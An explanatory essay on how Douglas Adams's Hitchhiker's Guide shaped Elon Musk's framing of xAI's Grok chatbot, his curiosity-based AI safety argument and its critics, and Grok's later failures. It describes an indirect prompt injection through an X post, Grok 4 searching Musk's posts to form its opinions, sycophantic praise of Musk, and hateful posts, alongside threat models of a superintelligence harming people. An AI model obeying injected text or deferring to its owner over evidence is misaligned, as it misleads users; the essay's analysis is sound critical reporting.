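# Elon Musk, xAI's Grok and Douglas Adams's Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy

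## Adams's story and what Musk took from it, 1978 to 2022

In *Announcing Grok* (2023), Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI presented its new chatbot, Grok, as "an AI modeled after the Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (*Hitchhiker's*) is a comic science fiction series by the English writer Douglas Adams, who died in 2001. It is named after the Guide, an electronic travel book in the story. Musk, who also runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, says he read Adams as a teenager, and had cited him in public for at least ten years before Grok appeared.

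Grok runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. This basic procedure includes no step that checks the answer against the facts, and xAI conceded in its announcement that Grok could generate "false or contradictory information" even with search tools.

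A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's first message. The model works from it just as it works from the user's own words. The developer can use it to request short answers, rule out certain subjects or call for jokes. A chatbot's persona is the tone and character it shows. Training can instil a persona too, but a few lines in a system prompt are often enough to change it, so a chatbot's manner is weak evidence of how its developer built the underlying model.

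### The Guide, the computers and the ship

Adams first wrote *Hitchhiker's* as a BBC radio comedy, broadcast in 1978, and turned it into a novel the following year. Penguin's *42 reasons why The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy is beyond brilliant* (2021) lists a stage play, a record, a 1981 television series, a 1984 computer game and further books that made it a five-volume "trilogy". Adams added and removed details each time. Musk talks about the book, so the 1979 novel is the version to compare with what he says.

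Its hero, Arthur Dent, wakes one Thursday to find the local council about to knock down his house to build a bypass. By the afternoon, an alien species called the Vogons has demolished the Earth. Arthur escapes with his friend Ford Prefect, who turns out to come from near Betelgeuse and to work as a researcher for the Guide.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, Adams describes the Guide as a poor reference book that sells very well. It has many omissions, and much of its content is "apocryphal, or at least wildly inaccurate". It has displaced the more pedestrian *Encyclopaedia Galactica* across part of the Galaxy because it costs slightly less and has "Don't Panic" on its cover in big, friendly letters. Countless travellers have written for it under a succession of editors, and their prejudices show in entries such as the one that calls the marketing division of a robot manufacturer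 "a bunch of mindless jerks". The entry on the Earth is just "Mostly Harmless". The Guide compiles entries but does no reasoning, and two computers carry out the novel's search for the meaning of life.

A race of hyperintelligent pan-dimensional beings builds a computer called Deep Thought because arguments about the meaning of life keep interrupting their favourite sport. Two programmers ask it for the Answer to "Life, the Universe, and Everything". Two philosophers burst in to protest that the machine will put them out of work. Deep Thought calms them by explaining that the calculation will take seven and a half million years, and that they can live very well in the meantime by disagreeing in the press about the result. When the day comes, it announces "Forty-two". It tells the appalled descendants of its makers that it has checked the work thoroughly, but that they have never known what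 the question is, and once they do, "you'll know what the answer means".

Deep Thought cannot find the Question, but it designs a greater computer that can, one so complex that organic life is part of its workings, and names it the Earth. The Magratheans, who make planets to order, build it. The pan-dimensional beings pay for the work and run the program, living on the planet as mice. The program needs ten million years, but the Vogons destroy the planet five minutes before it finishes, and the Question is lost. By the time Arthur hears this story, the Magratheans are halfway through building a replacement.

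Slartibartfast, the Magrathean coastline designer who tells Arthur this, thinks the chance of finding out what is really going on is so remote that one should "hang the sense of it" and keep busy. He says he would rather be happy than right, but when Arthur asks whether he is happy, he says no.

Arthur and Ford travel in the *Heart of Gold*, a stolen prototype with an Infinite Improbability Drive, which takes the ship through every point in the universe. Physicists had declared such a drive virtually impossible. A student sweeping up the laboratory after a party reasoned that a virtual impossibility must be a finite improbability. He worked out exactly how improbable the drive was and fed the figure into an existing machine, along with a cup of hot tea, which produced the drive. The physicists lynched him after he won a prize for it.

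The ship's brochure also advertises its robots and computers, which the Sirius Cybernetics Corporation has fitted with "Genuine People Personalities". The doors sigh with satisfaction as they close. The shipboard computer opens with "Hi there!" and says it only wants to make everyone's day nicer. Zaphod Beeblebrox, the Galactic President who stole the ship, tells it to shut up and tries to do his sums on paper. Marvin, a robot with a "brain the size of a planet", calls himself a personality prototype and is so miserable that crossing a room takes great effort. Adams treats the personalities as a marketing department's bad idea, because they sell the machines but nobody aboard enjoys them.

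### Musk's citations, 2013 to 2022

On 22 January 2013, the journalist Alison van Diggelen interviewed Musk on stage at the Computer History Museum in California and published the conversation as *Transcript of Elon Musk Interview*. She asked what about *Hitchhiker's* had fired his imagination. Musk said that somewhere between the ages of 12 and 15 he had "an existential crisis" and looked for the meaning of life in books. The house had some Nietzsche and Schopenhauer, which he advised nobody to read at 14. *Hitchhiker's* came next, seemed "quite positive" by comparison, and taught him that "a lot of times the question is harder than the answer". He said that if people can phrase the question properly, the answer is the easy part. He argued that understanding the universe better would help people know what to ask, so it would be good to "expand the scope and scale of consciousness and knowledge".

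Musk was 41 when he told this story about his early teens, so it is better evidence of what the book meant to him in 2013 than of what he made of it as a boy in South Africa in the 1980s. His impression of its mood is reasonable, even though the Earth blows up near the beginning. According to Penguin, Adams believed writers had to be positive about the future, or else end up in *Blade Runner*.

Two years later, Vance's biography *Elon Musk* (2015) gave almost the same account. In a passage on his early reading, Musk credits Adams with the point that working out which questions to ask is "one of the really tough things". He presents the rest as his own thinking, saying he "came to the conclusion" that people should increase the scope and scale of human consciousness in order to ask better questions, and that the only sensible thing to strive for is "greater collective enlightenment".

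Musk also made lighter references to Adams. Asked in 2015 for his favourite fictional spaceship, he chose the *Heart of Gold* because "It does the most unexpected things", as Gizmodo's *Why Elon Musk Loves Hitchhiker's Guide To The Galaxy's Heart Of Gold* reported. On 27 September 2016, while presenting SpaceX's plan for colonising Mars to a congress in Guadalajara, he said that the company would probably give the same name to the first ship to go there. He said he liked the infinite improbability because "our ship is also extremely improbable". Wall (2016), in *Elon Musk Plans to Name 1st Mars Colony Ship 'Heart of Gold'*, gave 2024 as the earliest launch date, but the ship did not launch that year. Before that talk, SpaceX had named its two ocean landing platforms after starships in the novels of another writer, Iain M. Banks.

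The best-known tribute was launched on 6 February 2018, on the first flight of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, a 70-metre rocket with 27 engines that could carry, according to Reisinger (2018), more than 140,000 pounds of cargo. The flight might well have failed, so SpaceX put no real payload on it. The test still needed a dead weight in the payload's place, and Musk supplied his own red Tesla Roadster, with a mannequin in a SpaceX spacesuit at the wheel. The rocket's upper stage sent the car into an orbit around the Sun that reaches beyond the orbit of Mars. Cameras broadcast the view on the way up, and the dashboard screen showed the words "Don't Panic".

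In the December before the launch, someone asked Musk on Twitter whether the car would carry a copy of *Hitchhiker's*. He replied "Yes" and promised a towel and the sign as well, according to collectSPACE's *Elon Musk's Tesla Roadster leaves Earth with 'easter eggs'* (2018). The towel is another of Adams's jokes, since the Guide recommends one as the most useful thing a hitchhiker can own. The sign is clearly visible in the video. The evidence for the book and the towel is Musk's word, and the picture feature *SpaceX's Epic Road Trip Photos* also relies on him for both.

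The rest of the cargo suggests a general taste for science fiction and jokes. It included a quartz disc holding Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy and, on the dashboard, a toy Roadster with a toy spaceman inside. Musk said afterwards that he liked the absurdity of a normal car in space and that "silly and fun things are important". The message on the screen comes from the cover of the Guide, where it helps sell an unreliable book, and has no connection with 42, the Question or the growth of consciousness.

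Musk returned to these ideas in 2019 and put the claim more strongly. Jeffrey Kluger, an editor at *Time* magazine, interviewed him for CBS about the Moon and Mars, and asked towards the end whether he would go himself. In CBS News' *Extended transcript*, Musk replies that he would like to, but that SpaceX is not a personal quest, then adds that "my favorite philosopher is Douglas Adams". He said Adams was essentially saying, "The universe is the answer; what are the questions?" Musk said he bought into this philosophy. He argued that expanding the scope and scale of consciousness would help people see what to ask, and that settling other planets and keeping Earth's climate sustainable both serve that end.

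Earlier in the same interview, Musk gave different reasons for founding SpaceX. He said he had kept expecting people to go further than Apollo 11, but nobody did. His first idea was only to land a small greenhouse on Mars, so that the pictures would excite the public and Congress would raise NASA's budget. He also found a future among the stars exciting, and he thought a second planet would keep "the light of consciousness" going if disaster befell the first. None of these reasons depends on Adams's book. The interview shows that Musk considers his ventures to be in keeping with *Hitchhiker's*, but not that the book led him to them.

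In June 2022 he told the Tesla Silicon Valley Club much the same thing. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk On How To Understand The Meaning Of Life*, he argued that people should stop asking what the meaning of life is. He said the universe is the answer and the real problem is to formulate the question.

### From questions to consciousness

Together these statements form an argument. The universe is the answer, but people lack the questions that would make sense of it. More consciousness, with more knowledge, would find better questions, so humanity should spread to other planets, look after this one, and learn.

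Musk took the idea of the missing question from Adams, whose computer Deep Thought tells its makers that they never knew what the question was. The novel also fits Musk's view that the question is harder than the answer, since the Answer takes seven and a half million years to find and the Question takes ten million on a far better computer. But Musk reverses the order, because he thinks that a well-phrased question comes first and makes its answer easy to find. In the novel, Deep Thought produces the Answer first, with great labour, and the Question would only explain it.

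The novel never says that the universe is the answer; its answer is 42. Musk did not put it that way to van Diggelen in 2013 or in the passage that Vance quotes, but by 2019 he was presenting it as Adams's own message. Critics have since accused him of misreading the book, and on this point, at least, he attributed his own words to Adams. Forty-two is funny because it is useless. The people who wanted an answer had never worked out what they were asking, and a number alone doesn't help them do so. People can investigate the universe, so Musk's version turns a joke about a botched enquiry into a reason for doing science.

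The link between consciousness and better questions is also Musk's own, as he indicated to Vance. The closest parallel in *Hitchhiker's* is the Earth, a computer whose living creatures help work out the Question. But they don't know they are doing this, and Adams never suggests that more of them, or wiser ones, would improve the result. He does give one person a breakthrough without any increase in the scope and scale of consciousness. On the first page, a girl alone in a café in Rickmansworth realises how to make the world a good and happy place, but the Vogons destroy the planet before she can get to a telephone.

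Musk also offers little argument for the link. It is somewhat plausible, since science keeps raising questions that nobody could have framed a century earlier, and more people with more knowledge will presumably raise more of them. It is harder to say whether any of those questions would bear on the meaning of life, and he doesn't say how anyone would recognise the right one.

Musk's view of what people should do about all this doesn't come from the novel. The phrase "scope and scale" is loose enough to justify many projects, and schools would seem to fit it as well as rockets do. The projects Musk named in 2019 were space settlement and a sustainable climate, the two fields in which his companies already worked.

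Oddly, when Musk made the case for a second planet to Kluger, he did not mention the one part of Adams's plot that would have helped him. The pan-dimensional beings ran their whole search for the Question on a single planet, kept no copy, and lost ten million years of work when it was demolished. Slartibartfast, who has to help build the replacement, does not conclude from the loss that a second planet is needed. He is working on Africa and giving it fjords because he likes them.

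## What xAI claimed for Grok in 2023

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, almost four months before Grok. The company's stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe", as Metz and McBride reported in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (2023). Two days later he said xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to McBride and Metz in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'* (2023). Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018.

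The references to Adams began on the first day. In one of its first posts on Twitter, xAI asked what the most fundamental unanswered questions were. Musk replied by asking what the most fundamental unknown questions were. Once you know what to ask, he wrote in the post, as printed by Search Engine Journal, "the answer is often the easy part, as my hero, Douglas Adams, would say". Dupré's *Elon Musk Launches AI Company, Promises to Unlock Secrets of Reality* describes the picture he attached as a screenshot showing that the numbers in the launch date, 7-12-23, add up to 42.

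The National (2023) reported that Musk "seemingly" chose the date for that reason, and the hedge is right. His post is good evidence that he knew about the sum and wanted people to notice it, but he may have picked the day to fit, or somebody may have spotted the sum later. Exactly one date in each month of 2023 adds up to 42 in this way, so the match would have been easy to arrange but could also have been luck.

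On 14 July xAI's founders introduced themselves in a public audio discussion on Twitter. In the transcript hosted by Readwise, an engineer called Ross says he wants to create tools "to ask the right questions in the Douglas Adams mindset". Another speaker jokes that, as with 42, it may take more computing to generate an interesting question than to answer it. In the novel, too, finding the Question takes a more powerful computer than finding the Answer.

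Musk also reworded the mission as "what the hell is really going on", which Adams's character Slartibartfast thought nobody had much chance of finding out. Musk said he would not call anything artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks, until it had solved at least one fundamental question. He gave the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859, as an example and asked where the solution was.

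### The wording of the announcement

xAI dated *Announcing Grok* 3 November 2023. It described the chatbot as a very early beta, the best it could do with two months of training, and offered it to a limited number of users in the United States. The main promises come in the opening lines. Grok is "intended to answer almost anything" and, "far harder", to suggest what to ask. It has "a bit of wit" and "a rebellious streak". It will answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject, and it has live information from X, as Musk had by then renamed Twitter, which he owns.

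xAI gave no figures for how often Grok or its rivals turned questions down. Pringle (2023), in *Meet Grok*, reports that ChatGPT told *Fortune* it would not answer questions about political bias or propaganda, conspiracy theories or "nonsensical content". But chatbots describe their own rules unreliably, so this is weak evidence of what ChatGPT really refused.

The announcement uses neither "truth" nor "curious", although Musk had been using both words since the summer. Instead, xAI wrote that it wanted its tools to assist humanity's "quest for understanding and knowledge" and to be useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views". These are hopes about what people will gain from Grok, a weaker commitment than a promise that its answers will be true. xAI admitted that Grok could produce false or contradictory information, and called reliable reasoning the most important direction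 for research. It listed plans that might help, such as having an AI look up references and check intermediate steps with outside tools.

In July, the founders had been more ambitious and wanted to build models that discover the truth instead of imitating text. Speakers at the launch talk complained that a model trained to predict the next word from internet text will give answers that are popular but wrong. If nearly everyone believed that the Sun goes round the Earth when such a model was trained, it would give that as its answer. Four months later, xAI explained Grok's errors as ones that affect "all the LLMs trained on next-token prediction". LLM is short for large language model, and a token is a word or piece of a word. Grok could also draw on search tools and live posts, but the underlying model was the kind that the founders had criticised.

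### What "modeled after" could mean

xAI could have used "modeled after" to mean that Grok, like the Guide, is a reference work on everything, or that it has a comic tone. The phrase could also have referred to training, for instance that Grok learned its manner from Adams's writing.

The announcement best supports comparing Grok to the Guide as a reference work. xAI writes that Grok is modelled on the book, "so intended to answer almost anything", which makes breadth the point of the comparison. The rest of that sentence, about suggesting questions, fits the Guide less well, since the Guide has no part in the search for the Question. xAI seems to have combined the reference book with Musk's favourite idea about questions, which comes from a different part of the story. The announcement does not explain how Grok would suggest questions.

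xAI mentions the wit in a separate sentence, which does not refer to Adams. Most readers connected the two anyway, and Pringle took the comparison to cover "intended breadth and tone". Musk soon confirmed it. Das (2023), in *Elon Musk reveals the guiding principle for xAI's Grok chatbot*, quotes a post in which he says that Grok's personality follows *Hitchhiker's* "with a heart of gold". This is an ordinary idiom for kindness and also the name of the ship in the story. It is an awkward ship to invoke in praise of a machine's personality, since its passengers can't stand the cheerful computer.

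Musk had already demonstrated the humour on 4 November, when he posted Grok's reply to a request for instructions for making an illegal drug. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's AI startup xAI unveils Grok, its first generative AI chatbot*, Grok produced a mock list of steps that began with getting a chemistry degree, followed by "just kidding" and a warning that the drug was illegal and dangerous. In effect, Grok declined the request with a joke, so the example shows its humour better than it shows any willingness to answer questions that other chatbots reject.

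In another post that weekend, Musk wrote that Grok "loves sarcasm" and jokingly added, with shrugging and laughing emojis, that he had "no idea who could have guided it this way", implying that he had done so himself. The post is quoted in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Launches X's AI Tool Grok, a 'Rebellious' Rival to ChatGPT*. Pringle (2023) reported that within a week Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, were arguing on social media about whose language model was better, and that Altman mocked Grok for "cringey boomer humor".

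Nothing in the announcement supports the reading about training. xAI says it first trained a prototype, Grok-0, with 33 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved it over two months into Grok-1, the model behind the chatbot. xAI also names the software it used and describes how it catches failing chips before they disrupt a training run. It reports that Grok-1 scored 73% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and 63.2% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Those scores were higher than those of GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, but lower than those of GPT-4, which scored 86.4% and 67%.

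Since those tests were online and might have been in the training data, xAI also gave the models a Hungarian school-leaving exam in mathematics that was published after it had collected its data, and marked the answers by hand. Grok-1 got 59% and GPT-4 got 68%. This was a careful check for a young company to make, which makes it more noticeable that xAI does not explain in the announcement how it made Grok witty, or mention using Adams's text.

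In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from the same month, Fridman, who had tried Grok, notes that it has "a regular mode and there's a fun mode", and Musk replies that he is to blame for the second. If users could switch the humour off, it was probably not built very deeply into Grok-1. Developers can create such a switch with a few lines of instructions, though Musk did not say how xAI had done it.

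In the same conversation he gave the comparison a more serious meaning, calling *Hitchhiker's* a book of philosophy disguised as a book of humour. He repeated his view that expanding consciousness helps people see what to ask, but this time he specified consciousness "digital and biological". Adding "digital" extends to AI an argument that he had previously used for settling Mars. It also assumes that a computer program can be conscious, or at least that it can help people see what to ask in the way consciousness is supposed to. He did not argue for either assumption.

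Adams made the Guide unreliable. If Grok resembled it closely, Grok would have an answer for everything, but many of the answers would be wrong and would show the contributors' prejudices. The live feed from X makes Grok more like the Guide, because posts on X, like the Guide's entries, come from many people with varying regard for accuracy. Fortune's *xAI's 'rebellious' Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* (2023) doubted that the feed would be the advantage Musk claimed, given the misinformation on X. The comparison therefore works as a description of Grok's breadth and manner, but it is a poor advertisement for its accuracy. Musk told Fridman that "underlying the humor is an aspiration to adhere to the truth of the universe", which nobody in the novel would say of the Guide.

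The name Grok comes from another writer and better fits xAI's aim of understanding the universe. Robert Heinlein invented the verb "grok" for his novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it is a Martian word for profound, intuitive understanding. The Conversation defines it as "to understand intuitively or by empathy" and notes that people in computing use it too.

### Musk's argument that curiosity makes AI safe

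Musk also claimed in 2023 that a superintelligence, a future AI that outdoes any human at anything, would favor humanity if it were curious and truth-seeking. This claim is missing from the Grok announcement. On the evening of xAI's launch, in a discussion with two members of Congress, he said that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could but did not think a pause was realistic. The next best thing, he said, was to "grow an AI in a good way", which to him meant making it "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* quotes him as saying that such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity". At the launch talk two days later, he added that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.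 He said he is a huge fan of Mars but finds it much less interesting than an Earth with people on it.

He preferred this to programming morality into an AI because somebody has to decide whose morality it will be, and because a moral rule can flip into its opposite. He called the second problem the Waluigi problem, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. The idea is that a model that has learned exactly what counts as good behaviour has also learned what counts as bad, and a small push might turn one into the other. Musk argued that truth is immune to this, because there is no such thing as "not physics". He also cited HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew after receiving orders it can satisfy only by deceiving them, as a reason never to force an AI to lie.

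Scott Alexander replied within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He sympathises with the motive, because he finds it creepy to give an AI the values of one particular culture and thinks doing so might permanently stop moral progress. But he argues that a maximally curious AI would be dangerous, and that nobody knows how to build one anyway.

He sums up the danger by saying that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ...". An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might study happy people until it had learned what it wanted to know, then move on. Or it might scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations. These cases are deliberately lurid, but they show a gap in the argument. Musk compares an Earth with people to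 a planet of rocks, but a superintelligence could do many other things with the Earth and the people on it. It could find humanity far more interesting than rocks and still prefer one of those alternatives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. They make this argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence.

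Alexander's technical objection is that reinforcement learning rewards some actions and penalises others, but many different goals can fit the same record of rewards. Suppose xAI rewarded an AI for acting curious, and it explored jungles and sent probes to Neptune. It might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which it could get, once powerful enough, by destroying the solar system so that nothing was left to know. Or it might have learned to value complexity, and random noise is more complex than people. Alexander grants that every AI company has this problem. He thinks xAI's plan makes it worse, because an AI that follows orders can be told to be curious and later told to stop, while one built to be curious above all would have no reason to obey the second order.

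*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes Musk's claim to have avoided the question of whose morality to use. It argues that curiosity is a preference for some truths over others. People care far more about what Arthur told Bob about Charlie than about the number of valence electrons in carbon, although the chemistry matters more. A developer who wanted an AI to share human curiosity would have to decide whose curiosity to copy and then get the AI to adopt it, which is about as hard as doing the same for morality. The objection is strong because Musk has little reason to expect an AI to find humans interesting unless it shares human curiosity.

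Alexander also doubts the Waluigi problem. He points out that OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against praising Hitler, and it has never flipped into a Nazi. If the effect were real, he says, a curious AI could also flip into one that prefers boring moon rocks to people. Musk's remark that nobody can invert physics doesn't answer this, because an AI's interest in the facts could change even though the facts stay the same, and an AI that knows the truth can still lie about it.

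Musk does not appear to have answered Alexander directly, but he faced similar objections when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in 2026. Patel observed that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have instead made protected zones for them. This is some evidence that a cleverer species may spare a weaker one, though life in a reserve is much less than the flourishing future Musk hopes for.

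Musk gave a better answer when Patel asked why an AI would not find robots more interesting than people. He said that eliminating humanity would free up only enough resources for a tiny increase in the number of near-identical robots, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This is a partial reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, since a superintelligence might need to give up very few resources to spare people. It is a weaker reply to Alexander, whose imagined AI keeps the information by scanning people first. Zvi Mowshowitz called Musk's ideas on the subject "confused at best" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

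Musk told Patel that these were probabilities and that an AI might not follow its mission. He also said he would remind Grok that humanity is "your daddy" and that it should expand human consciousness. With that instruction, Musk would be choosing what Grok should value, which he had hoped in 2023 to avoid by relying on curiosity.

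## How Grok's humour and truth-seeking turned out, 2024 to 2026

The method Musk proposed to Patel, giving Grok its values by instruction, was not new by 2026. xAI had long used written instructions to set Grok's manner and to correct it when something went wrong.

### Modes and personas

Musk first teased an "Unhinged Mode" in April 2024. In January 2025, TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an 'Unhinged Mode'* quoted xAI's help pages, which described a mode that would give answers "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", "much like an amateur stand-up comic who is still learning the craft". TechCrunch could not find the mode on X. In late February, Nolan (2025) listed it among Grok's features in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

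The line about the amateur comic is a decent joke, but it sets a lower standard than the "bit of wit" of 2023, because an answer can be offensive without being funny. Users do at least choose the mode, unlike the passengers on the *Heart of Gold*.

Ordinary Grok would swear on request in a way that ChatGPT would not, according to TechCrunch, but at that stage it still hedged on political subjects.

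In August 2025 the system prompts for several Grok personas became public. The OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas*, an entry in its AI incidents database, collects the press coverage. TechCrunch named an "unhinged comedian" and a "crazy conspiracist" in its headline, and 404 Media quoted one of the cruder instructions in its own. Social Media Today described the personas as ones xAI still planned to release.

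The comedian character is much more sarcastic than Grok was in 2023. The conspiracist is harder to reconcile with truth-seeking, although anyone who picks that character presumably knows what to expect. These prompts are evidence of what xAI wanted from Grok's humour, but not of whether anyone found it funny.

It is less clear what became of the fun mode that Musk had mentioned to Fridman. *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), which gives xAI's instructions as of 4 May 2025, lists a voice mode, a think mode and two others, but no fun mode. It also omits Unhinged Mode, so the list is evidently incomplete.

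### The Guide in Grok's instructions

In March 2024 xAI released the parameters of Grok-1 for anyone to download. The model has 314 billion parameters and uses about a quarter of them for any one token. xAI said it had not tuned the model for any particular task. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who follows Grok on his weblog, noted how little the company disclosed about the training data, which it described only as "a large amount of text data".

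This version of Grok-1 was the raw text predictor, before the further training that makes a chatbot. Any deliberate resemblance to Adams must have come later, from that training or from a system prompt. His novels may well be in its training text, as they may be in any collection that size, but that would not mean Grok-1 was modelled on the Guide.

The Grok 3 prompt of May 2025 does not mention Adams, the Guide or humour. It mostly covers documents, charts and questions about subscriptions, and includes a request for "the shortest answer you can". Later that month xAI began publishing prompts on GitHub. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes the prompt for Grok's replies on X, in which xAI calls the chatbot "extremely skeptical" and gives it "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality".

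A Grok 4 prompt that Willison reproduced in part in July 2025 sounds more like the original announcement. It opens by calling Grok "a curious AI" that is "intended to answer almost any question", almost the same words xAI used in 2023 to explain what it meant by modelling Grok on the Guide. The lines Willison reproduced do not mention the book.

*Hey, I'm Grok 4* (2025), a web page from November that appears to be the chatbot's description of itself, lists Grok's inspirations as the Guide and Jarvis, the computer butler in the *Iron Man* films. It also offers humour and sarcasm "on demand". The page is weak evidence about xAI's instructions to Grok, because Grok could have learned the comparison from press coverage in its training data.

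A published prompt is good evidence of what a developer wanted on a given date, provided it is the prompt actually in use. Even a prompt that mentioned the Guide would reveal little about how xAI built Grok, because a developer could get much the same style from a rival's model by giving it the same line. xAI could also have rewarded Adams-like answers during training without mentioning the Guide in the prompt.

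### Truth-seeking: four failures and their repairs

Musk thought Grok had started out biased, and a study cited by TechCrunch found that it leaned left on transgender rights, diversity programmes and inequality. In December 2023 he blamed the web pages in its training data, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense", and pledged to move Grok closer to neutral. Several of the failures that followed came from attempts to steer the chatbot.

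In February 2025, users of X found that Grok's system prompt, which anyone could read at the time, had a new instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone. xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. According to Nolan, Babuschkin also said that Musk was never involved and that the system was working as it should.

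He was right that openness had helped, since outsiders noticed the line. But one employee had been able to make Grok discard evidence that embarrassed its owner without needing approval from anyone at xAI.

Grok could still be blunt about Musk, telling *Fortune* that he "amplifies disinformation". A week earlier, it had told users that Musk and Trump both deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said xAI had patched it. Grok's criticism of its owner counts in its favour, but its bluntness is weak evidence that its answers are accurate.

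That same month Fabian Stelzer found a weakness in the live feed from X that xAI had advertised in 2023. Grok 3 apparently searched X for relevant posts every time it composed a reply. Stelzer published a post containing a nonsense word and, in decorative lettering, an instruction to write a haiku. When someone then gave Grok the nonsense word, it found the post, treated the text as an instruction and produced a haiku praising an AI product called Glif. Willison explains that this is an indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger hides commands in material that a chatbot will read. Anyone with an X account could tamper with Grok's answers this way.

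In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a racist conspiracy theory, in replies to people who had not asked about it. xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change to the prompt and responded by publishing its prompts from then on. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* quotes instructions not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media" and to give "truthful and based insights", "based" being slang for boldly unfashionable. These lines direct Grok's scepticism at mainstream sources, and a chatbot that doubts newspapers more than anonymous posts will make different mistakes, though not obviously fewer.

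The worst episode came in early July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI looked for the cause by running ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. In findings quoted by Willison, it blamed three lines in the prompt. In these lines, xAI had told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging". xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to set aside its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the conversation.

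All three lines concern Grok's persona. If xAI's diagnosis is right, the instructions to be engaging overrode those to be truthful, at least when Grok was replying to offensive posts.

This explanation may be incomplete. Willison had first suspected two other lines in the published prompt. One told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and the other told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The lines xAI blamed were missing from the prompts it had published, although it had promised only two months earlier to publish its prompts. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that no small change to a prompt could push other companies' models so far, and that xAI must have been laxer about safety in general. His argument is persuasive, because a prompt can only bring out behaviour that training has left possible.

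xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, in the same week. Users who asked for its opinion on controversial subjects soon saw it searching X for Musk's posts first. For a question about the conflict in Gaza, it searched his account for "Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza". xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it knew who had made it, and so looked up what the company or Musk had said. Asked for its surname, Grok 4, which has none, searched the web, found a viral meme about the "MechaHitler" posts and answered "Hitler".

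xAI fixed both problems with more instructions. It told Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and that it should not trust outside sources about its own identity. If xAI's explanation is correct, nobody had ordered Grok 4 to consult Musk. That clears the company of rigging the answers, but it means that a model sold as truth-seeking had arrived at deference to its owner without any order to do so.

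The new instruction not to borrow Musk's opinions did not stop Grok from praising him extravagantly. Landymore recalls in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* that in November 2025 users found Grok would rate Musk a better role model than Jesus Christ and a genius comparable to Isaac Newton.

### What Grok's test scores measure

Throughout these episodes Grok did well in tests of ability. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmarks into one index, scored Grok 4 at 73 on its release, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 70) and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus (64). In August 2026 Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on that index, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026).

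These are strong results from an independent tester, but they measure general capability, and a model can solve hard problems and still repeat a conspiracy theory when its instructions encourage it to. The company's own figures are slightly closer to a measure of everyday reliability. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), published after xAI had changed its name to SpaceXAI, gives Grok 4.7 a score of 56.7% on a test of clinical reasoning, compared with 48.5% for Grok 4.6, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.1% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On a benchmark of legal work, Grok 4.7 led with 19.6%, against 6.7% for Fable 5.1 and 2.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok improved quickly and was competitive with its rivals, but these figures don't support Musk's claim that it is more truthful than those rivals.

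### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of roughly 885,000 articles written by Grok as an alternative to Wikipedia. Musk plans to rename it Encyclopedia Galactica, a title from Asimov's *Foundation* stories. Adams parodied the Encyclopedia Galactica as a staid reference work outsold by the Guide, on which Musk modelled Grok.

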